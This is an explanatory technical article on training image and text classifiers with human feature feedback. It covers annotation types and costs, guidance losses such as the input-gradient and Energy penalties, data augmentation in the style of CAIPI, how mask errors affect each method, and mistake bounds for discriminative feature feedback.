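# Training models with human annotations of right and wrong input regions: feature feedback, rules and the effect of noise

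## What annotators mark and what can be wrong with the marks

Feature feedback is information that a person gives a machine-learning model about the parts or properties of an input, in addition to the input's label. For a photograph labeled "waterbird", an annotator might draw a box around the bird to show where the evidence is, or indicate that the water behind it should not count as evidence. Researchers use feature feedback to keep models from relying on accidental patterns in their training data, and to train models on fewer examples. Annotators work fast, disagree with one another and make mistakes, so the value of their feedback depends on how much error the training can tolerate.

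### A bird classifier that relies on water

Waterbirds is a widely used test case. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, made it by pasting photographs of birds onto pictures of water or land. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. According to *Just Train Twice* (2021), 95% of the training waterbirds appear on water and 95% of the landbirds on land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. Sagawa and colleagues trained a standard network that reached 97.3% average accuracy with backgrounds mixed as in training, but 60.0% on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background.

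The background in Waterbirds is a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but not where the model will be used. A shifted test is a test set in which the shortcut does not predict the label. The Waterbirds test set is a shifted test because each kind of bird appears equally often on water and on land.

The 56 exceptions are at least some evidence against the water rule. *On Guiding Visual Attention with Language Specification* (Petryk, Dunlap and colleagues, 2022) uses Waterbirds-100, a harder variant with no exceptions. Looking at the bird and looking at the background give the same answer on every training image, so more images of the same sort would not separate the two rules. *Right for the Right Reasons* (Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez, 2017) builds the same ambiguity into images of five by five pixels. In one class, the four corners were the same colour and the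 three top-middle pixels were all different colours; in the other class, neither condition held. Either rule was enough for perfect accuracy. The network learned the corner rule every time training was restarted, and nothing in the labels could have led it to the other rule instead.

An annotation is a mark that a knowledgeable person makes on an input to show which part should, or should not, drive the prediction. Software stores it as a mask, a grid or list with a one (marked) or zero (unmarked) for each pixel, patch or word. To compare the annotation with the model's behaviour, researchers compute an attribution map, which estimates how much each part of the input contributed to the prediction. A common method measures how strongly the output changes when a pixel changes slightly. The survey *Leveraging Explanations in Interactive Machine Learning* (Teso, Stammer and colleagues, 2022)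 gives the example of a model that mistakes a husky for a wolf. The attribution map highlights the snow, and the user marks the snow as irrelevant. Training can then include an added term, the guidance loss, that penalises disagreement between the map and the annotation.

The comparison is only as good as the map's faithfulness, the degree to which the map reflects what the model actually uses. Rao, Böhle and colleagues (2023) warn in *Studying How to Efficiently and Effectively Guide Models with Explanations* that popular attribution methods are often not faithful. If the map is unfaithful, training could move the highlighted area onto the bird while the model keeps using the water. Even a faithful map doesn't show which property of the highlighted area the model uses. Teso and colleagues point out that if the map highlights a red sports car, the user cannot tell whether the model relies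 on the car, on its being a sports car or on its colour. The human's mark also specifies a place but not a property.

### Forms of feedback and their cost

The most detailed mark on an image is a segmentation mask, which follows the outline of the object pixel by pixel. A bounding box is a rectangle around the object, and a squiggle is a freehand line drawn across it. A click picks out one spot on the object, and a keypoint is a click on a named part, such as the tip of the bill. *What's the Point* (Bearman, Russakovsky and colleagues, 2015) works out how long most of these marks take on everyday photographs from PASCAL VOC, a collection with 20 kinds of object. The figure for boxes comes from *Mask-guided sample selection for Semi-Supervised Instance Segmentation* (2020), which counts annotation time in the same way. For specialist images, *Weakly Supervised Deep Nuclei Segmentation Using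 Partial Points Annotation in Histopathology Images* (2020) reports how long one pathologist took to mark cell nuclei in eight images with about 600 nuclei each.

| Annotation | Photographs, seconds per image | Cell nuclei, minutes per image |
|---|---|---|
| Label only | 20.0 | – |
| Clicks (photographs: one per kind of object; nuclei: one each) | 22.1 | about 14 |
| Squiggles | 34.9 | – |
| Bounding boxes | 38.1 | 67 |
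| Segmentation masks | 239.7 | 115 |

The photograph times include the label, so a click adds about two seconds, boxes about 18 and masks about 220. With the label included, masks take six times as long as boxes in photographs. For nuclei they take less than twice as long, presumably because outlining something so small takes little longer than boxing it. Finding an object and naming its category can take longer than drawing the box. For COCO, another large collection of photographs, *Pointly-Supervised Instance Segmentation* (2021) gives a total of 50.2 seconds per boxed object, of which drawing the box takes seven.

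Annotators can also mark images more coarsely, or mark fewer of them. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026) describes a detector that learned to separate bird from background in Waterbirds from 287 extra images with marks on whole patches. A competing method needed pixel-level masks.

Models now draw many masks. *SAM 3* (2025) presents a model that outlines everything in an image that fits a short phrase. *MaskWAM* (2026), which introduces a robot-control model, used it to mark objects in recorded episodes, with people checking the results. Annotating 50 episodes took about three minutes, and 91% of episodes needed no human correction. When the instruction didn't make clear which object it meant, a person clicked on the first frame, which took five to ten seconds. So for objects that are easy to name, the human work has shrunk to choosing and checking.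 The time saved is unlikely to be as large when the relevant region is a faint lesion that only a specialist would recognise.

In text, the counterpart of a region is a highlighted phrase. Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko (2007), in *Using “Annotator Rationales” to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization*, timed four people who sorted film reviews into positive and negative, with and without highlighting the passages that justified the choice. Highlighting roughly doubled the time for three of them and multiplied it by about 4.5 for the fourth. The overhead is modest because a reader has to find some evidence anyway to choose a label. Zaidan and colleagues also suggested eye tracking as a way to collect the same information without extra work from the annotator. It needs equipment, though, and people also look at things that are irrelevant to the answer.

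A labelled feature pairs a property with a class and needs no example. *Learning from Labeled Features using Generalized Expectation Criteria* (Druck, Mann and McCallum, 2008) gives the word "puck", which is a strong sign of hockey when sorting texts about baseball from texts about hockey. In the paper's experiments, one minute of labelling words led to 80% accuracy in telling texts about IBM computers from texts about Macs, while ten minutes of labelling documents led to 77%. That task suits the method well because single words identify the class.

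### "Use this", "ignore this" and rules for many inputs

An annotation can mark relevant or irrelevant material, and the two require different knowledge. An annotator who marks the water as something to ignore must already suspect that the model might rely on it, while marking the bird requires only knowing what the task is about. Petryk and colleagues rely on this difference, assuming that a user can describe the task without assuming that the user knows the biases in the data.

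The two kinds of mark also differ in what they imply about unmarked regions. Ross and colleagues define a mask in which a one means "this should be irrelevant" and a zero places no constraint on the model. Many other methods start from a mask of relevant regions and treat everything outside it as irrelevant, which the annotator may not have meant. If an annotator marks only one of two ducks, such a method will penalise the model for using the other. *RES* (Gao, Sun and colleagues, 2022) avoids this problem by storing separate masks for important and unimportant pixels and leaving any pixel that neither mask covers out of the guidance loss.

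Feedback also varies in how many inputs it covers. A box or highlight applies to one example, while a rule states a condition that applies to many. Teso and colleagues give the example of a loan model that approves an applicant if the salary exceeds 50,000 and the age exceeds 24. Changing one clause of such a rule changes the treatment of many applicants at once, which saves effort and makes the consequences easier to foresee. But a mistake in the clause affects just as many applicants, and two experts may write rules that conflict. Ross and colleagues also object to judging features for a whole dataset, because many features matter only in the context of particular examples, such as grey pixels, which are irrelevant in a corner of the sky but decisive on a gull's wing.

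Some forms of feedback fall between marks on single examples and rules for a whole dataset. *Discriminative Feature Feedback with General Teacher Classes* (Bar Oz, Lechner and Sabato, 2025) studies a protocol in which the learner might call an animal a zebra and show an earlier zebra as its reason. The teacher would answer that the animal is a horse and, unlike the earlier one, has no stripes. This feedback comes from a pair of examples but names a property that applies to many others. Petryk and colleagues start instead with one phrase for the whole dataset, "a photo of a bird". CLIP, a model trained on 400 million captioned images from the web, then turns the phrase into a separate map of relevant regions for each photograph. Writing the phrase takes seconds, but the maps are coarse, at seven by seven cells before enlargement, and their accuracy depends on how well CLIP can find the object.

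### Kinds of error

A coarse annotation covers the right area but also includes irrelevant material. A noisy annotation is misplaced, incomplete, inconsistent between annotators, or random. Distinguishing these problems is useful because a method that handles one may fail on another.

| Error | Example |
|---|---|
| Region too large | A box around a pelican takes in the sea on both sides of it. |
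| Region too small | The outline runs inside the body and cuts off the bill. |
| Misplaced | The outline has the right shape but sits half on the water. |
| Incomplete | The picture shows two ducks and the annotator marks one. |
| Attached to the wrong class | In a picture of a duck and a sparrow, the annotator clicks the sparrow as the waterbird. |
| Inconsistent between annotators | One person marks the whole bird, another only its head. |
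| Random | A file mix-up pairs every photograph with some other photograph's mask. |

Boxes are usually too large because few objects are rectangular. Hand-drawn outlines can include too much or too little. In an example from Gao and colleagues, a quick outline of wildflowers cuts off some of their edges and misses one flower entirely. They consider such omissions typical because people stop once they have marked enough regions to make the decision convincing. Instructions can encourage this. Zaidan and colleagues told their annotators that they didn't need to mark everything and could skim passages that looked unpromising, such as plot summaries.

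Most clicks land on the right class. When Bearman and colleagues asked crowd workers for one click per class of object, 7.2% of clicks landed on a pixel of a different class. When they asked for a click on every object, workers missed 7.9% of the objects and put 14.8% of clicks on the wrong class. Some of those clicks were counted as wrong because workers clicked on small or blurry objects that the reference masks left out. Bearman and colleagues cite an error rate of 25% for boxes from other work, but it is hard to compare directly with the rates for clicks because a box has four edges that must be placed correctly.

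Annotators can disagree without any of them being wrong. *SAM 3* accepts that a mask for "person" may or may not include the person's backpack, and it uses three annotators on its main test set to capture several readings. In the film-review study, the annotators differed mostly in thoroughness. The least thorough marked about five phrases per review and the most thorough about eleven. The most thorough annotator marked, at least in part, 80% of the phrases the least thorough had marked, while the least thorough marked 40% of the other's. Annotators rarely contradicted each other outright, but one highlighted four phrases as praise that another partly highlighted as support for a negative verdict. *MAGI Multi Annotated Explanation Guided Learning* (2023) describes a practical difficulty with medical collections. Some annotators skip some images, and the records often do not show who made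 which mark, so nobody can learn an individual's habits and correct for them.

Researchers usually test a method against such errors by simulating them. *MaskWAM* illustrates four standard operations on a mask: erosion shrinks it, dilation enlarges it, a shift displaces it and dropout deletes part of it. Real errors may be less evenly distributed. In masks of blood vessels, *Decoupled Single-Mask Annotation Noise Detection via Cross-Sectional Patch Self-Consistency* (2026) found that errors varied with the direction, size and brightness of the vessel. A consistent bias is more worrying than random error because a model can learn it. If every outline in Waterbirds included a rim of water, the shortcut would always lie inside the marked region, and the marks would do nothing to stop the model from relying on it.

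Such errors are also hard to spot afterwards, because a misplaced boundary in a finished mask looks just like a correct one. *iSAGE* (2026), a system for labelling aerial and satellite images, gives this as a reason not to outline everything. Its annotators click only where the evidence is clear and leave the rest unmarked.

### From document retrieval to neural networks

Feature feedback is older than deep learning. Bar Oz and colleagues trace it to Croft and Das, who proposed it in 1990 for document retrieval. *Active Learning with Feedback on Features and Instances* (Raghavan, Madani and Jones, 2006) extended active learning, in which the system chooses the examples it wants labelled, by letting people also judge which words mattered. Zaidan and colleagues used highlighted phrases in 2007, and Druck and colleagues used labelled words in 2008. All three methods were for classifying text.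 In 2017, Ross and colleagues extended the approach to neural networks in general by penalising the model's sensitivity to regions marked as irrelevant. They used a soft penalty instead of deleting those regions because human masks may be imprecise. In 2022, Gao and colleagues found that most methods still assumed clean and accurate annotations. Most tests had also used simple or artificial images, so Rao and colleagues ran theirs on PASCAL VOC and COCO, with boxes instead of outlines.

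## How annotations enter training

Annotations can enter training in two ways. The first adds the guidance loss to the training objective, the quantity that training minimises. The second leaves the objective unchanged and adds training examples in which the irrelevant regions look different. Researchers have proposed several versions of each, and the same mistake in a mask can be harmful in some versions but not others.

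### The joint objective

A classifier normally trains on the classification loss alone, usually cross-entropy. For one image, cross-entropy is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the correct class. It is 0 if that probability is 1, about 0.69 if it is one half, and grows without limit as the probability approaches 0. Gradient descent, the standard training procedure, calculates how the loss would change if each of the model's weights changed slightly, then moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss.

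Guided training adds the guidance loss, multiplied by a number λ that sets its strength:

$$L = L_{\text{class}} + \lambda \, L_{\text{guide}}$$

*Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel, 2026) describes the guidance loss in general terms as a comparison between the annotation and the output of an explanation function. This function takes the model, the input and the label and returns an attribution map. Developers can choose the explanation function and the comparison separately. Both usually have to be differentiable, because gradient descent adjusts each weight according to how a small change in it would change the loss.

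In Waterbirds-100, where every training waterbird is on water, a model that uses the water and a model that uses the bird can have the same classification loss. The guidance loss distinguishes them because only the model that uses the water has high attribution outside the marked bird. An image without an annotation adds no guidance loss, so developers can annotate part of a dataset and train on all of it. By including annotated images in every batch (the small group of images that gradient descent processes in one step), Ross and colleagues could switch a model from one rule to another with 50 annotated images instead of about 1,000.

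The strength λ is hard to choose. If it is too small, the guidance has no effect, and if it is too large, the classification loss becomes negligible and the model does no better than guessing. Developers usually choose such settings by measuring accuracy on images held out from training, but here those images contain the same shortcut, so a model that relies on water scores well on them. Ross and colleagues recommend raising λ until the two terms are roughly equal, and in their test, being off by a factor of ten made little difference.

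The best λ for one setting is a poor guide to the best λ for another. *Right for Better Reasons* (Shao, Skryagin and colleagues, 2021) used the same kind of penalty with λ = 1,000 on handwritten digits and λ = 0.0001 on images of five by five pixels. Dembinsky and colleagues chose λ by accuracy on test images with randomly assigned shortcuts. This is a fair way to measure how well a method can do, but a developer who has only the original data cannot use it.

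### Computing the attribution map

The simplest attribution map is the input gradient, the rate at which the output changes with each pixel. Suppose a model's score for "waterbird" is three times the strength of a bird signal plus twice the strength of a water signal. The gradient is 3 for the bird and 2 for the water, so penalizing the water's gradient penalizes the weight 2. In a neural network, the gradient differs from image to image. It is computed by backpropagation, which works backwards through the layers from the output. Ordinary training uses backpropagation to calculate how the loss depends on the weights. To get an attribution map, the software continues back to the pixels, which takes a similar amount of computation to making a prediction.

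Rao and colleagues also tested a map that multiplies each pixel's gradient by the pixel's value. In the many networks that consist of linear layers and ReLUs (units that pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero), this product is the pixel's linear contribution to the output.

Grad-CAM, another widely used method, works on a coarser grid at a later layer. Each cell of this grid holds values for many channels, and each channel responds to some visual pattern. Let $F_{c,u,v}$ be the value of channel $c$ at cell $(u,v)$ of a grid with $h \times w$ cells, and let $z$ be the model's score for the class in question. Grad-CAM first computes a weight for every channel and then the attribution of every cell:

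$$\gamma_c = \frac{1}{hw}\sum_{u,v}\frac{\partial z}{\partial F_{c,u,v}}, \qquad a_{u,v} = \max\Big(0,\ \sum_c \gamma_c F_{c,u,v}\Big)$$

The weight is the channel's average effect on the class score. A cell has high attribution if it contains a lot of the patterns that raise the score.

Faruqui and Dubey (2026), in *Learning from the Right Regions*, use Grad-CAM to guide chest X-ray classifiers. One X-ray can show several abnormalities, so they compute a separate map for each abnormality and compare it only with the boxes that radiologists drew for that abnormality. With one combined mask, a model could satisfy the guidance loss while predicting an enlarged heart from the region inside a box around a lung nodule.

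A gradient describes how a model responds to small changes in an image, but not to larger ones. *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations* (2023) illustrates the problem with a classifier that has two inputs and should ignore the second. Training with a gradient penalty made the boundary between the classes locally insensitive to the second input, but the boundary still curved, so a large enough change in that input could flip the prediction. Strongly smoothing the model's parameters straightened the boundary. An image classifier with the same problem would not react to a slightly different shade of water but would react if forest replaced the water.

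### The cost of second derivatives

The attribution map is the derivative of the output with respect to the pixels. Lowering the guidance loss by gradient descent therefore requires a second derivative, which measures how the map changes with the weights. For example, consider a network with one input $x$, two weights $w$ and $v$, and output $v \cdot \max(0, wx)$. When $wx$ is positive, the input gradient is $vw$. A squared penalty on this gradient is $v^2w^2$, and its derivative with respect to $w$ is $2v^2w$, so training shrinks $w$ towards zero.

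The example also shows why the penalty can influence the training of a ReLU network. Such networks are piecewise linear, so a small change in $x$ leaves the gradient $vw$ unchanged, but training requires only that the gradient change with $w$, which it does. *A Closer Look at Double Backpropagation* (Etmann, 2019) shows that the same holds for ReLU networks in general. The penalty can jump when a unit switches on or off, though averaging over a batch smooths out many of these jumps.

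Etmann also works out how much computation a gradient penalty adds. Training with the penalty amounts to ordinary backpropagation through a network of twice the depth, in which the first half makes the prediction and the second half computes the gradient. For a network with $L$ layers, one training step without a penalty takes $2L-1$ of the computationally heavy operations that involve a layer's weights. With a penalty it takes $5L-2$ in general, but only $4L-1$ in some cases, such as when the penalised gradient is that of the classification loss, which training computes anyway. For 50 layers, these counts are 99, 248 and 199, so a step with the penalty takes about two to two and a half times as much computation.

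Training takes much more computation when every class has its own map. With 20 classes and 50 layers, penalizing each class gradient separately would take 3,079 operations, about 31 times as many as a step without guidance. Etmann's faster algorithm for ReLU networks reduces this to 2,099, which is still about 21 times as many.

Researchers have found several ways to reduce this computation. Ross and colleagues add up the log-probabilities of all the classes and take a single gradient of the sum. Rao and colleagues randomly pick one of the classes present in each image and guide only that class's map. They also tried computing the map at a later layer so that the backward calculation does not have to reach the pixels, which made training up to twice as fast.

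Faruqui and Dubey keep the second derivatives for one of their four architectures. For the other three, they treat the Grad-CAM channel weights as fixed numbers when differentiating the guidance loss. This takes less computation, but the loss can then change the layers that produce the grid of features without directly correcting how later layers use those features.

A more elaborate map does not have to slow training much. Shao and colleagues multiply the input gradient at each pixel by an estimate of how much changing that pixel in a training image would change the model's weights. This estimate already contains a second derivative, yet a training run on small images of digits took nine minutes instead of seven. They warn that training may fail to converge if the map is unfaithful.

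### Four guidance losses

Let $M_i$ be 1 if pixel $i$ lies in the region marked as relevant and 0 otherwise. Let $a_i$ be the pixel's attribution, and let $a_i^+ = \max(a_i, 0)$. A hat, as in $\hat a_i$, means that the software has divided the map by its largest absolute value.

The earliest of the four losses is the input-gradient penalty of Ross and colleagues, often called "right for the right reasons" after their paper. Their mask marks irrelevant pixels, so let $R_i$ be 1 for those and 0 for all others, and let $p_k$ be the predicted probability of class $k$:

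$$L_{\text{guide}} = \sum_i \Big( R_i \, \frac{\partial}{\partial x_i} \sum_k \log p_k \Big)^2$$

Changing a pixel that the annotator marked as irrelevant should not change the predicted probabilities. Squaring penalizes positive and negative effects equally, and it penalizes one large effect more than several small ones with the same total. As a side effect of summing over classes, the two terms in a two-class problem cancel when the model is exactly undecided, so the penalty mainly affects confident predictions.

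Ross and colleagues considered requiring large gradients in relevant regions instead, but decided against it. If a model is already 99.9% certain that it sees a waterbird, a slightly clearer bill hardly changes the probability, so the gradient there should be small even though the bill matters. Nobody knows in advance how large the gradient should be, either. Shrinking the irrelevant gradients avoids both problems. The penalty disappears if the annotator marks nothing, and becomes a general penalty on sensitivity if the annotator marks every pixel. Drucker and Le Cun had shown in 1992 that such a general penalty can improve accuracy on new data.

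Rao and colleagues generalise the penalty to any attribution map and apply it to everything outside a box:

$$L_{\text{guide}} = \sum_i (1 - M_i)\, \hat a_i^{\,2}$$

This version treats every unmarked pixel as irrelevant. Shao and colleagues instead allow three mask values, and describe 1 as discouraging the use of a feature, −1 as encouraging it and 0 as leaving it alone. But their printed formula squares the mask value together with the attribution, so −1 has the same effect as 1. Anyone who wants to encourage a feature would have to change the formula.

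The L1 loss measures the average distance between the map and the mask, over $D$ pixels:

$$L_{\text{guide}} = \frac{1}{D} \sum_i \big| M_i - \hat a_i^{+} \big|$$

It reaches zero only when the map matches the mask exactly, with full attribution at every marked pixel and none elsewhere. If the mask is a box around a pelican, the map must give full attribution to the bird and to the sea in the corners of the box.

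Per-pixel cross-entropy uses the logarithm of the attribution at the marked pixels:

$$L_{\text{guide}} = -\frac{1}{\sum_i M_i} \sum_i M_i \log \hat a_i^{+}$$

It also penalizes any marked pixel with less than full attribution, and the penalty is especially large for pixels with almost none, because the logarithm of a number close to zero is very negative. Attribution outside the mask does not enter the formula, so a model can keep using the water as long as it also has high attribution all over the bird.

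Rao and colleagues proposed the Energy loss for use with boxes. It is based on the share of positive attribution that falls inside the mask:

$$L_{\text{guide}} = -\,\frac{\sum_i M_i \, a_i^{+}}{\sum_i a_i^{+}}$$

The Energy loss is lowest when all the positive attribution lies inside the box, whether it covers the whole box or one feather. Multiplying the whole map by ten doesn't change the loss, which depends only on the share of positive attribution inside the box. Unlike the squared penalty, the Energy loss ignores negative attribution. If a model treats trees as evidence against "waterbird", the trees have negative attribution for that class, and the loss doesn't discourage the model from using them.

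Faruqui and Dubey use one minus the share, which differs from the formula of Rao and colleagues only by a constant. They don't ask the model to fill the box, because a rectangle around a lesion also contains healthy tissue, and a loss that requires attribution throughout it would teach the model to treat healthy tissue as a sign of disease. They also count only attribution of at least half the maximum, because boxes are often much larger than the finding. This threshold weakens the penalty on shortcuts, so a marker at the edge of the X-ray adds nothing to the loss if its attribution is 40% of the maximum.

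### Changing the data

The other route adds training examples instead of putting the attribution map into the objective. In *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?*, Teso and Kersting (2018) introduced CAIPI, which converts a person's corrections into new examples. CAIPI starts with a large pool of unlabelled examples and a model trained on a small labelled set, then repeats the following steps.

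1. The software selects an informative example from the pool, typically one on which the model is uncertain, and the model predicts its label.
2. An explanation method identifies the components, such as words or parts of an image, that contributed most to the prediction. Teso and Kersting use LIME, which alters the input many times and fits a simple model to the resulting predictions.
3. A person checks the prediction and the explanation. If the prediction is wrong, the person supplies the right label. If the prediction is right but the explanation contains irrelevant components, the person marks them.
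4. For each marked component, the software makes a few copies of the example, changes that component and keeps the label.
5. The software adds the example and its copies to the training set and trains the model again.

A person who marks three components, with five copies for each, adds 15 examples. Teso and colleagues apply the procedure more loosely to their husky example, where the user corrects both the label and the explanation. The copies show the same husky with random pixels in place of the snow, and all are labeled "husky". A model that relies on snow will misclassify some of the copies, so the ordinary classification loss discourages relying on it.

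Adding copies of an example that differ only in an irrelevant feature can teach a linear model to ignore that feature. Suppose the model's score is $w_1 \cdot \text{dog} + w_2 \cdot \text{snow}$, and two copies have the same dog value but snow values of 0 and 1. If both copies get the same score, $w_2$ must be zero. Teso and Kersting make the argument for support vector machines, classifiers that try to keep every training example at least a certain distance from the boundary between classes. Copies exactly at that distance have equal scores, so the differences between them cannot affect the model's output. Copies further away need not have equal scores, so the extra examples push the model to rely less on the irrelevant component but don't guarantee that it becomes independent of it.

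How the software changes the component matters a great deal. Teso and Kersting list random values, a fixed alternative, and values from other examples of the same class as possible replacements. The last option would be useless in Waterbirds-100, where it would replace water with water from another waterbird picture. Ross and colleagues consider the need for such choices a drawback, because every kind of data needs its own rules for making sensible changes. Teso and colleagues add that the copies take up storage space and that training with a guidance loss is faster for larger models. However, CAIPI works with any classifier, including decision trees and other models without useful gradients.

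In *Explanatory Interactive Machine Learning for Bias Mitigation in Visual Gender Classification*, Satriani, Slijepčević and colleagues (2026) adapted the method to photographs of people, using existing outlines of each person in place of a user's corrections. The software made one, three or five copies of each selected image and altered everything outside the outline, for instance by inverting the colours or reducing their number. Both of these changes leave shapes visible, so a model might still recognise a kitchen, for example, and use it to predict gender. Satriani and colleagues acknowledge that bias based on clothes can also survive, because clothing falls inside the outline and is therefore marked as relevant.

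Dembinsky and colleagues tested two alternatives to altering the background: training on the object alone, and discouraging confident predictions on images with the object removed. Training on the object alone made their models more robust than penalties on the map did, at least for shortcuts that a mask could separate from the object. The gains were smaller and less consistent when the shortcut was a colour cast over the whole picture, because the cast also covers the object.

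Random changes may also miss the changes that matter. Teso and Kersting suggested generating only the copies that would influence the current model. A related approach searches for the change to the irrelevant region that most damages the prediction, and trains the model to withstand it. *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations* reports that this search becomes difficult when there are many irrelevant features, as in a photograph, and that adding a penalty on the map then helps considerably. Satriani and colleagues also used both methods, first adding altered copies and then training with the gradient penalty.

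### An example with four cells

An example picture has four cells that contain, in order, an object, the grass next to it, plain background and a watermark. The object determines the label, but the watermark predicts it just as well in the training data. A correct model has attribution (1, 0, 0, 0), and a model that uses only the watermark has (0, 0, 0, 1). The table gives the four losses for different masks. The gradient penalty uses the generalised form from Rao and colleagues, and the Energy loss is one minus the share, so that 0 is the best value in every column. The cross-entropy column replaces zero attribution with 0.01 because the logarithm of zero is infinite.

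| Mask | Model uses | L1 | Cross-entropy | Gradient penalty | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact (1, 0, 0, 0) | Object | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Exact (1, 0, 0, 0) | Object and watermark | 0.25 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Coarse (1, 1, 0, 0) | Object | 0.25 | 2.30 | 0 | 0 |
| Coarse (1, 1, 0, 0) | Object and grass | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Misplaced (0, 1, 0, 0) | Object | 0.5 | 4.61 | 1 | 1 |
| Misplaced (0, 1, 0, 0) | Watermark | 0.5 | 4.61 | 1 | 1 |
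| Everything (1, 1, 1, 1) | Object | 0.75 | 3.45 | 0 | 0 |
| Everything (1, 1, 1, 1) | Watermark | 0.75 | 3.45 | 0 | 0 |

Which annotation errors matter depends on the loss. With the coarse mask, which resembles a box around the object, the correct model has an L1 loss of 0.25 because the mask includes grass that receives no attribution. If the attribution spreads to the grass, the loss falls to 0, so the guidance favors a worse model. Cross-entropy pushes in the same direction. The gradient penalty and the Energy loss do not push the correct model to change, but they also do not correct a model that uses the grass as well as the object, so a coarse mask cannot protect against a shortcut inside it.

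The order changes when a mask is too small. Suppose the object fills the first two cells and the annotator marks only the first. A correct model now has attribution (1, 1, 0, 0) under the mask (1, 0, 0, 0). Cross-entropy is 0, the L1 loss is 0.25, the Energy loss is 0.5 and the gradient penalty is 1. A model that uses both the object and the watermark has the same losses under an exact mask, so cross-entropy penalises neither model. None of the losses can distinguish a forgotten part of the object from a watermark, because both appear only as attribution outside the marked region.

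With the misplaced mask, all four losses penalise the correct model as much as the watermark model and don't penalise a model that relies on the grass. Whether the model then learns to rely on the grass depends on the classification loss. If two classes are equally common and the grass is unrelated to the label, a model that uses only the grass has to guess, so its classification loss is 0.69. With the Energy loss and every mask misplaced in this way, the correct model's total loss is λ and the grass model's is 0.69, so the correct model has the lower total as long as λ is below 0.69. If only one mask in ten is misplaced and the rest are exact, the totals are 0.1λ and 0.69 + 0.9λ, and the correct model's is lower at any λ. But if the grass predicts the label in the training data, the grass model has no classification loss, and masks that consistently land on the grass give it the lower total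 however small λ is.

A mask that covers the whole picture contains no information about where to look. The gradient penalty and the Energy loss are 0 for both the correct model and the watermark model, so neither loss corrects the watermark model. L1 and cross-entropy penalise both models by the same amount and push both towards a map that covers the whole picture.

Altering the data outside the mask, as Satriani and colleagues do, behaves like the Energy loss and the gradient penalty in most of these cases. With the coarse mask, the software changes the plain background and the watermark and leaves the object intact, as the developer wants, but the grass remains available as a shortcut. With the mask that covers everything, the software changes nothing. With the misplaced mask, it alters the object but keeps the label, which adds pictures to the training set whose labels no longer match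 what they show. In the original CAIPI procedure, the person marks only irrelevant components. Forgetting to mark the watermark therefore leaves that shortcut in place but does no other harm, while marking the object by mistake produces the same kind of mislabelled pictures. Teso and Kersting assumed correct and complete feedback in their experiments, and suggest giving the altered copies less weight when the feedback may contain errors.

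## What has been proved about imperfect feature feedback

Theorems about feature feedback cover whole families of problems, but each one depends on an assumption about how the feedback can go wrong. The most precise guarantees are for discriminative feature feedback, the protocol from the zebra example. In this protocol, the teacher names a difference between two examples instead of marking a region.

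### Telling two animals apart

*Learning from discriminative feature feedback* (Dasgupta, Dey and colleagues, 2018) introduced the protocol with an animal classifier. Each round has up to four steps.

1. A new animal arrives, such as a seahorse.
2. The learner predicts a class and cites an earlier animal with that label. Here it predicts "mammal" and cites the horse.
3. If the prediction is right, the teacher gives no feedback.
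4. If it is wrong, the teacher gives the correct class, fish, and names a feature that the seahorse has and the horse lacks, such as living in water.

Living in water only has to separate a group of fish that includes seahorses from a group of mammals that includes horses. It doesn't separate all fish from all mammals, because dolphins live in water too. Formally, the animals fall into $m$ groups that the learner doesn't know, and all members of a group have the same label. For any two groups with different labels, there is a single feature that every member of one group has and no member of the other has, and the teacher must always name such a feature.

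Dasgupta and colleagues ran their learning algorithm on a collection of 101 animals with 21 yes-or-no features. A program played the teacher and picked at random among the features that distinguished the two animals. The first animal was a frog, so "amphibian" became the default prediction. The table shows the first four mistakes.

| Animal | Prediction (cited animal) | Correct class | Feature named | Effect on the rules |
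|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worm | Amphibian (frog) | Other | No backbone | New rule: no backbone → other |
| Girl | Amphibian (frog) | Mammal | Milk | New rule: milk → mammal |
| Herring | Amphibian (frog) | Fish | No legs | New rule: no legs → fish |
| Sea snake | Fish (herring) | Reptile | No fins | Fish rule becomes: no legs and has fins → fish |

When no rule matches an animal and the default is wrong, the learner creates a rule. When a rule matches an animal from another class, the learner narrows that rule. The sea snake got its own rule only when it came up again and the learner misclassified it as an amphibian. The run ended with eight rules after 14 mistakes.

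With a teacher who always follows the protocol, the learner makes at most $m^2$ mistakes. Each mistake adds exactly one condition to one rule, so the total number of conditions bounds the number of mistakes. A rule always matches the whole group of the animal that prompted it, so each group prompts at most one rule, and there are at most $m$ rules. A rule gains another condition only when it wrongly matches an animal from another group, and the new condition excludes that entire group, so a rule has at most $m$ conditions, including its first. Nine groups, one for each rule in the example and one for the default, would allow up to 81 mistakes. The bound does not depend on the total number of features, which can even be infinite.

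A reviewer for NIPS 2018, which accepted the paper, objected that the protocol shifts the effort of building the model to the user. After the researchers replied, the reviewer agreed that naming a feature is not much harder than labelling, but still found the learner too passive.

A more serious problem for real teachers is that the feature must hold for whole groups, and a person comparing two animals may name a difference that holds only between those two. If the teacher had distinguished the sea snake from the herring by saying that the snake lives in warm seas, the fish rule would permanently exclude every tropical fish, because this algorithm never removes a condition.

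### When the teacher breaks the protocol

In *Robust Learning from Discriminative Feature Feedback*, Dasgupta and Sabato (2020) allow for exceptions, which are examples where the teacher's label or feature may be arbitrarily wrong. These can be animals that don't fit simple rules, such as the penguin and the platypus, or plain mistakes. Let $k$ be the number of exceptions.

The original algorithm can in principle handle exceptions if each one is treated as its own group. But any two groups with different labels must be separable by a single feature, so splitting off one odd animal can mean splitting other groups too. With $d$ features, $k$ exceptions can require up to $dk$ extra groups. Dasgupta and Sabato construct a case in which a single group becomes at least $d+1$ groups. If the number of features is unlimited, the guarantee is useless.

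Their own algorithm narrows a rule only after the teacher has named the same feature against it more often than exceptions alone could explain, and it deletes a rule if the teacher names too many different features against it. *Improved Robust Algorithms for Learning with Discriminative Feature Feedback* (Sabato, 2022) gives a much better bound for a simpler method. The learner narrows rules immediately, as the 2018 algorithm does, but deletes any rule that reaches $m$ conditions. A rule narrowed only by correct feedback never reaches $m$ conditions, so the learner deletes only rules that an exception has affected. It creates at most $m+k$ rules and deletes at most $k$ of them, which limits the mistakes to $m(m-1)+mk$.

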